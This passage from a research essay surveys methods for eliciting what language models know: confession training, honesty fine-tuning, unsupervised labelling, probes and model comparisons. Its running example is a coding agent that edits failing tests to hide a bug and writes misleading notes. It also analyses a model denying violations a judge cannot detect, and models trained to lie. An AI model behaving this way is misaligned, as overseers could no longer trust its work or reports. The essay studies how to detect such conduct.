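OpenAI tested the model on sets of tasks that were designed to provoke misconduct and differed from those in training. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it broke instructions. It would be about one in nine if the model broke them in 40% of cases, but nearly half if it did so in only 10%. The higher violation rate is more plausible because the tasks were meant to provoke violations.

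Nearly all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Training a model to confess therefore seems to do little to reveal facts the model lacks. For example, a coding agent that weakens a test it believes is outdated knows of no violation to confess, even if the edit hides a bug.

Showing that the training data does not contain the answer is also harder here than with quiz questions. The training tasks differed from the test tasks, but both involved breaking instructions, so the judge's scores could have taught the model which kinds of violation are common and what standard the judge applies.

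A judge is also a kind of labeller, so the model might learn to confess only what the judge would otherwise discover. Suppose the judge catches a false denial with probability $q$ and wrongly rejects a true admission with probability $r$. If a confession earns 1 point when the judge accepts it and nothing otherwise, an admission earns $1-r$ on average and a denial earns $1-q$. Admitting the violation pays only if

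$$q > r$$

An agent that edits a test in plain view has good reason to admit it, because $q$ is high. For a flaw that the judge can't see, $q$ is close to zero, and even a small chance that the judge disbelieves the admission makes denial the better choice. A model that simulates the judge would therefore admit the edit and deny the hidden flaw. An honest model would admit both, but training on violations the judge can check would reward the two models equally.

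OpenAI expects the model to report honestly because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a made-up one that passes the judge. ARC's proposal to penalise computation relied on a similar idea. The assumption is plausible for an agent that knows what it did, since it can point to the line it edited. But a denial can be as short as "I followed all the instructions", which requires no invented details.

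One experiment supports OpenAI's view. The researchers used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions, and the model being trained learned to exploit this judge in its answers. It could have done the same in its confessions, but they became more accurate during training, according to a stronger evaluator, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations. This is good evidence against the fear that any imperfect judge will produce dishonest confessions. It is weaker evidence about violations the model isn't aware of, or about a judge that punishes true admissions because it can't verify them. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept with little data and computation.

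Other methods of rewarding honesty carry the same danger. The talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* warns that a model trained against a lie detector may learn to evade it and remain dishonest.

### Honesty training for models that lie

A model can easily look up a secret objective in its prompt. Knowledge stored in the model itself is a harder test, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses censored Chinese models for this. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, two Qwen3 models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

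The researchers fine-tuned these models on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Some examples showed the assistant answering honestly after an instruction to deceive, and others showed it confessing to a deception earlier in the conversation. The researchers then asked the models 90 questions on censored subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts, such as the symbols people use to commemorate the protests. The fine-tuning was among the most reliable ways to increase truthful answers, though no method removed all the false ones. Since the examples didn't cover the censored subjects, the models must have already known the additional facts they reported.

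The choice of questions probably made the task easier. The researchers looked for questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers, and largely avoided those the models always refused, so the models were often already close to answering honestly. But the models could also recognise their own falsehoods when asked to check them, almost as well as an uncensored model could. This suggests that they lacked the habit of answering truthfully on these subjects more than they lacked the facts.

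Models deliberately trained to lie give similar results. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty and prompts that encourage honesty worked best of the methods they tried. A digest of the study, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that fine-tuning raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%.

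The remaining 35% is hard to interpret. The fine-tuning may have failed to elicit knowledge that the models had, or training them to lie may have changed what they believed. Cooney and colleagues could not rule out the second possibility for most of the test models they reviewed.

Fine-tuning has been less successful at teaching models to detect lies than at teaching them to stop lying. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat models given only a suitable prompt, and larger prompted models often beat the detectors.

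The results may differ from those for secret objectives because the models lacked different things before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 had access to its secret objective but wouldn't mention it, so changing that habit was enough. A model prompted to look for lies already tries to report them, but fails when it can't tell that a statement is false. If this explanation is right, general honesty training should help with an agent that leaves an edited test out of its summary, but not with one that doesn't understand what the edit did.

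### Labels from the model itself

Honesty training still uses examples that people have designed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses no external labels. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that are consistent with each other according to the model, then fine-tunes the model on them. Because the data contains no labeller's verdicts, the model cannot learn a labeller's habits from it.

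Two things determine how well a set of labels fits together. The labels must be mutually predictable, which means that the model can predict each one after reading all the others. They should also not contradict each other. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives a label when the other labelled examples are in its prompt, $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to predictability.

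Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. One is that it is more harmless for a coding agent to hack unit tests than to write correct code, and another is the reverse. The other two compare lying and honesty in the same way. Each pair must contain one true and one false label. A model that has labelled honesty as more harmless than lying can easily predict that correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. If it gives each label a probability of 90% after seeing the other three, the labels' total log probability is about −0.6 bits. A set of labels that favoured both honesty and hacked tests might get only 30% per label, for a total of about −6.9 bits.

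No computer can try every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so the method builds the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and asks the model for the most likely label, given the examples already labelled.
3. It corrects any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and it becomes stricter as the search goes on.

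The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on these labels with that of models trained on labels from people or from an answer key.

| Task | External labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |
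| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The second result is doubtful because of the leak in TruthfulQA's consistency rule. The last result is the most informative about elicitation. The people who tried this task got about 60% right, so imitating them would not have produced a score near 80%. The model received no external labels showing who had written each post, so it must already have been able to tell.

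Wen and colleagues also compared the model's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and the model's labels worked better in all their tests. They suspect the model's labels match its understanding more closely, which fits Li and colleagues' finding about labels that match a model's beliefs.

Later work suggests that the search may matter less than it first seemed. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that prompting with randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the accuracy gained from many correctly labelled examples. Random labels can't teach the right answers, so the examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced. The researchers also had trouble reproducing the original method. On the task of comparing replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and developers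 without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop.

### A consistent view that isn't the right one

The method cannot find a standard that the model doesn't already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and its labels were no more accurate than guesses. A software team's private rule that nobody may edit tests on a Friday would be just as hard to elicit, so the team would have to teach it to the model or put it in the prompt.

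Common moral standards are easier to elicit. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied the method to everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Four models each labelled a sample of 2,024 such judgements with at least 81% accuracy. The models were less accurate at comparing how pleasant two situations were. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, reached 60% on that task and 86% on common-sense moral questions.

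The correct answers in these tests were other people's judgements, so a high score shows that a model can predict what a crowd would say and that it learned this before the fine-tuning. That ability may be enough for the standard part of reporting, where people's views decide the answer, but it would not help with a fact that the crowd gets wrong.

With the labeller removed from the training data, the model can still predict what reviewers, political parties or censors would say. Labels based on any of these viewpoints can be consistent and easy to predict from each other. A model that labels its own examples could therefore settle on either "the program is correct" or "a reviewer would approve".

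Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave models maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation instead of the character usually lowered accuracy by no more than 5 points, presumably because punctuation is less prominent to the model than somebody's opinion.

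In another test, the models judged political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. The methods included probes trained without labels and a method related to ICM that uses less compute, in which a model's predictions become examples for its next round. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models on the resulting labels, so they did not test Wen and colleagues' full procedure.

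*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains in theory why such methods work. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that have a short description under the pretrained model, and proves that self-improvement succeeds when that model closely approximates the process that generates the data. This partly answers the objection that a set of labels can be coherent but false, since most false sets should have longer descriptions under a well-trained model than the true set does. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the pretrained model. If most of its training text repeats the same mistaken belief about some kind of edit, the mistaken labels may be the most coherent ones.

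Logs of an agent's actions are also difficult because most actions are acceptable, whereas the usual tests contain about as many true examples as false ones. Canavan and colleagues used training sets of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, then tested whether the methods ranked malicious commands above safe ones. No method that learned from those sets scored above 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. According to Anthropic's post about ICM, the method also doesn't work with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into one prompt. A single session of a coding agent can be very long.

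A few labels on easy cases could help to pick out the right viewpoint. In the test with computer commands, a probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.67 with the 8B model. The number comparisons contained nothing about malicious commands, so the larger model's result also relied on knowledge that the labels could not have supplied. Combining easy labels with the model's own consistency only sometimes helped on the other tests.

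When people can't check a reporter's answers, they may not notice that it has learned the wrong viewpoint, because the answers would still be consistent and often confident. Canavan and colleagues found that the methods they tested were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about school mathematics. They warn that a reporter with the wrong viewpoint could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm, for instance if developers rely on these methods to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss.

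## Looking for the knowledge before fine-tuning and inside the model

A reporter that has learned the wrong viewpoint can still give consistent, confident answers, so evaluators also need evidence from other sources. They can question the original agent before fine-tuning, check whether its actions depend on the fact in question, or examine the numbers inside the network.

### Asking the original model many times

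If the original agent can already explain what a bad edit does, it didn't have to learn that from the labels. But one failed prompt is weak evidence that the agent lacks this knowledge.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, graded facts by how reliably a model recalls them. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen solved examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used these 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four grades.

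| Grade | Most likely answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not needed for the grade | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not needed for the grade | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

For example, the model sometimes named Punta Gorda as the capital of the Toledo District and sometimes Belmopan. Punta Gorda is correct, so the fact was maybe known.

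The grades predicted which facts fine-tuning could bring out. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one set of facts and tested it on others, so the training could not have supplied the test answers. The model got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right and, when training stopped early, at least 95% of the highly known ones. With fewer than ten prompts, the "unknown" grade was less reliable because it included more facts that the model could answer after fine-tuning.

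Evaluators would need an open-ended question to grade what a coding agent knows about an edit. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random would almost always get some of its ten most likely answers right, so the fact would look at least "maybe known". Evaluators could instead ask for an input on which the program now returns the wrong value. But if only one of 500 plausible inputs is right, a model that guesses still has a 27% chance of finding it at least once in 160 samples. A grade of "weakly known" is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless an uninformed control does clearly worse.

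This test can also miss knowledge because of how the prompt is worded. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small models invented facts in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." One model completed these sentences almost perfectly but never gave the capital after the list entry "- Capital of X:". A second model was trained on other facts in five question forms before it was taught the same new facts. It completed 97.7% of the list entries correctly, although list entries were not among the five forms. In a related experiment, replacing only the colon at the end of the list entry with "is" raised accuracy from 0.2% to 81.4% for a model trained like the first.

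An evaluator who had tried only list entries would have graded all these facts as unknown. The ten prompts in the grading method differ in their solved examples. It makes sense to vary the wording of the question too, because an agent might fail on "Does this edit hide a bug?" but correctly answer "What would the old test have caught?"

The practice with question forms helped even when the practice answers were wrong. After practice that paired every country with another country's capital, accuracy on two unfamiliar forms averaged 68%, compared with 1% without practice. Some of a reporter's improvement could similarly come from getting used to the question.

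Asking a model whether it knows something is an unreliable way to find out. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether they could answer questions, then fine-tuned them on facts. All seven became more accurate, but six became worse at distinguishing questions they could answer from ones they couldn't. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.739 to 0.519 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. After fine-tuning, a model may deny knowing things that it would get right if asked directly.

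### Known facts are learned faster

Developers can combine these grades with the training log. Gekhman and colleagues found that their model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The model did best on test questions when it had learned most of the known training examples but few of the unknown ones.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured the difference for individual facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their catalogue codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs (passes through the training data) to learn the terms with latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn the others. After 20 epochs, it had learned 98.4% of the first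 group and 69.7% of the second.

Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear in medical writing, which could also make terms easier to learn. The model learned terms faster when it had more latent knowledge of them, taking 1.0 epochs for terms it got right in at least 10% of samples and 3.4 for terms it got right less often. The study used only one model and one set of training settings, so the number of epochs would probably differ with others.

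The same speed difference makes description length useful as a measure of teaching. Grading also lets developers see which labels the model learned quickly. They could grade the facts behind each label before training, then check whether the reporter becomes accurate first on the edits the agent already understood.

This works best for isolated facts. A model can't work out a catalogue code from other codes, so it either already has some trace of the code or must memorise it. But verdicts on edits often follow a rule, and a reporter could learn an easy one, such as flagging vague notes, in one epoch even if it knew nothing about the edits beforehand.

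Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also tested terms from another catalogue that they had left out of the fine-tuning. The model initially got 379 of these terms wrong, but it got 22 of them right at some point during training. This was far more likely for terms the model had latent knowledge of, which suggests that fine-tuning had brought out existing knowledge. But fine-tuning also made the model forget. Of the 43 terms in that catalogue that it initially got right, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. A reporter may therefore miss a bad edit that the agent would have recognised before fine-tuning.

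In Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models learned in the same order. They learned the question format and the known facts in the first one or two epochs, and the unknown facts later. As they learned the unknown facts, their accuracy on known facts left out of training fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%.

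Kaplan and colleagues then trained only the attention layers of the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters). It answered 94.6% of the known training facts correctly but only 1.0% of the unknown ones, compared with 99.0% and 94.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Training only the attention layers could be a useful way to train a reporter. If a copy of the agent trained this way flags bad edits as well as a fully trained copy, the labels probably didn't have to add stored facts. But they could still have taught a rule for reading edits, because the experiment tested isolated facts and not skills.

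### Actions that depend on the fact

An agent's actions can reveal knowledge it never states. Suppose a project has 200 tests, and the agent's new program would fail six of them. Without running the tests, the agent edits exactly those six. Six tests chosen at random would match with a probability of about 1 in 82 billion, so the agent's choice must depend on something closely related to which tests the program fails.

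This is much weaker evidence if the agent has run the tests, because the output lists the failures and the agent only has to edit the files on the list. An evaluator should therefore withhold the output. They could also change the program so that a different six tests would fail, and see whether the agent's edits change to match.

An agent can know which tests would fail without knowing that editing them hides a bug. If it sincerely believed the six tests were outdated, it would edit the same ones. To test whether the agent knows the edit hides a bug, evaluators could prepare pairs of tasks with the same failing test, where the specification supports the old test in one task and the change in the other. If the agent explains its edit accurately when the change is right but writes a misleading note when the change is wrong, its behaviour depends on whether the edit hides a bug.

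The special cases in Ghosh's study are similar evidence. If a program follows the specification everywhere except on the one input in the altered test, the agent probably distinguished what the specification required from what the test required. Cooney and colleagues also relied on behaviour when they checked whether a model's French translations reflected its planted belief about the user's gender.

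A habit can produce the same behaviour without the knowledge. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took a small network that could count one letter, say "a", and fine-tuned it to count another, say "b". In the training data, the difference between the two counts was always the same. If there are always two more b's than a's, the network can count the a's and add two. A network that does this will correctly answer 5 for a string with three a's and five b's, but it will also answer 5 when there are three a's and nine b's.

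A coding agent could learn a similar shortcut. If the tests that failed during its training were usually the newest, it might have learned to edit new tests. In most projects, this habit would look like knowledge of which tests the program fails. The evaluator can tell the two apart by writing a program that fails only old tests. If the agent still edits the failing tests, the habit doesn't explain its behaviour, although another shortcut might.

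Behaviour is better evidence that an agent has some knowledge than that it lacks it. An agent that never edits a test may still know which tests would fail. It may have had no reason to act on that knowledge, or training may have discouraged it from doing so.

### What a probe reads

As a network processes a text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe, the kind of small classifier that Mallen and colleagues used on quirky models, is trained to predict some property from these activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives one of two answers depending on whether the total is above a threshold. Training the probe does not change the network.

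Evaluators could therefore train a probe on the original agent's activations to recognise edits that hide bugs. If the probe works on new edits, the activations contained relevant information before the reporter's fine-tuning began. But the probe also learns from labels, so its success could come from what the labels taught it rather than from what the agent knew. If the activations preserve every word of an edit, a large enough probe with enough examples could learn to judge edits itself, even if the agent had never worked out what they do.

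To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the probe a second task that it could learn only by memorising. Their real task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a verb, for example. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

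$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally good at the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units (numbers it computes from the activations before reaching a verdict) is almost as good at memorising arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. When selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe relied on the relevant structure or on something else (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), so the information may still be there.

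Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably just makes words easier to identify, which helps the probe memorise their labels.

For the coding agent, evaluators could toss a coin for each of 50 functions to decide whether to label every edit to that function "red" or "blue". Suppose a linear probe detects 88% of the edits that hide bugs and predicts 60% of the colours correctly, while a larger probe detects 90% of those edits and predicts 86% of the colours. The linear probe has a selectivity of 28 points and the larger one only 4, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about the agent.

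Later work criticised how these control tasks are built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about randomly assigned labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes description length as an alternative that needs less tuning.

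A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would help the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Evaluators worried that a probe relies on agents' notes could similarly shuffle verdicts among edits whose notes call the old test outdated.

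Even a selective probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Jain and colleagues found that a linear probe could still recover a network's original outputs after fine-tuning had taught it to give different ones. To test for use, researchers can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Jang and colleagues replaced the state just before the answer to a list entry with the state from an ordinary sentence, which raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. Inserting a random state of the same size didn't restore accuracy, so disturbing the activations doesn't explain the gain on its own. The matching experiment for the coding agent would shift its activations towards "this edit hides a bug" and check whether the agent leaves the test alone.

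### Probes trained without labels

A labeller's mistakes can cause errors in an ordinary probe, just as they can in a reporter. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training then reduces this loss, averaged over all the questions:

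$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The second stops the probe from minimising the loss by giving 50% to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the "Yes" texts' average activations from each "Yes" text's activations, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe doesn't simply learn which word comes last.

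The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. In a further test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of only one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

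The method does not determine which of the probe's two classes means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy, but they also suggest a way to choose without those answers.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether an edit was made on a Tuesday. It sets $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for Tuesday edits and the reverse for all others, so each pair adds up to one and is fully confident. The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still favour the truth in practice.

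Experiments suggested that probes tend to learn the most prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to a 70-billion-parameter model and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes did no better than chance on the reviews, and many detected the added word instead.

In the experiment most relevant to a reporter, the prompt introduced a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately, and their outputs depended little on the review itself. A probe trained on a coding agent could likewise detect whether the reviewer approved.

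Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text, rather than reading her opinion as such. A less direct experiment partly addresses this. Alice gave no view on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave her wrong answer for companies. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Other methods without labels were less affected, and probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments.

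The consistency requirement may not contribute much. A standard statistical method that ignores consistency and looks for the main direction in which the pairs differ made similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent one is not necessarily knowledge. Canavan and colleagues' test with an added character showed that the problem persists in newer work.

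### Comparing the network before and after

Researchers can also compare the reporter with the original agent to see what fine-tuning changed. Jain and colleagues did this with small networks whose abilities they knew in advance. Fine-tuning usually left an existing ability in place and added a thin layer of processing, which they call a wrapper. In the counting task, the ability is counting a's and the wrapper adds two.

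The fine-tuned network computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the original ability and $g$ is the wrapper. The researchers could often undo the wrapper by removing a few weights or neurons, and the network then did its original task again. Retraining it on some of the original data also restored the ability after only a few updates. They found similar results in a language model trained on simple children's stories.

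If removing a few neurons makes a reporter behave like the original agent again, the fine-tuning probably added only a wrapper around an existing ability. As with a small EDL, this doesn't show which ability the reporter uses. A wrapper around the ability to predict that a reviewer would object might be as small as one around the ability to recognize that the program is still broken.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* summarizes other studies that agree fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities. *TuCo* (2025) measures this adjustment for individual answers. At each layer of the fine-tuned model, it feeds the same activations into the matching layer of the original model and subtracts one output from the other. The difference is what fine-tuning contributed at that layer. In a model trained to report unwanted actions, this could show which flags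 depend most on the fine-tuning. However, even a small contribution can reverse a verdict, and a change of style can produce a large contribution.

Where fine-tuning changes a model may indicate what the model learned. Fu and colleagues found that training on facts changed the early and middle layers more, while training a model to judge whether it can answer changed mainly the late ones. If a model fine-tuned to report unwanted actions changes mostly in its late layers, it may have learned only a habit of reporting, but the late changes may also depend on small, easily overlooked changes in earlier layers.

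Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested for this by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another. Zhou used logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, to measure how strongly each combination preferred the fine-tuned model's next token over an alternative. The table shows how much this preference rose when the fine-tuned model's late layers replaced the original ones.

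| Fine-tuned model | With original early layers | With fine-tuned early layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-following models | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

OpenMath2's late layers worked about equally well with either set of early layers, but the instruction-following models' late layers lost most of their effect without the matching early layers.

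Zhou then trained two copies of the same base model on identical responses in four formats, changing only how the prompt asked for each format. One copy got an ordinary instruction, such as a request for JSON (a common data format), while the other had to learn an invented code for each format. Both followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, but the late layers depended more on the fine-tuned early layers in the copy that had to learn the codes. The difference between the copies averaged 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it had the same sign in all six pairs of training runs.

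This is some of the most direct evidence that models can learn the same answers in different ways, and that comparing their layers can show this. The familiar instructions drew on something the base model already understood, but it had to learn the codes. Developers could compare a reporter with two copies of the agent, one fine-tuned on a familiar judgement and the other on a judgement it must learn from scratch.

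However, no fixed number of logits indicates teaching. The gap between pairs of runs ranged from 2.09 to 9.50 logits, and two of the three Llama models that learned the codes had negative scores themselves. A score near zero doesn't prove elicitation either, because the late layers may have learned something new that works with the original early layers.

Comparing the two models' predictions can give a more readable description of what training changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same texts and ranks tokens by how much fine-tuning changed their scores. If a reporter's scores rose mainly for words such as "reviewer" and "approval", that would be a reason to suspect it imitates the labeller, though it might only have picked up the labeller's vocabulary.

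A crosscoder describes the activations of both models with one shared dictionary of features and lists the features found in only one model. A feature found only in the reporter may not be newly taught. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that apparent differences can come from how the dictionary was trained. In a toy model whose true features were known, one such difference appeared with a dictionary of 1,024 entries for 700 features and disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450. Developers could repeat the comparison with dictionaries of several sizes, and with a copy of the agent fine-tuned on shuffled verdicts. A feature that also appears in that copy probably has nothing to do with recognising bad edits.
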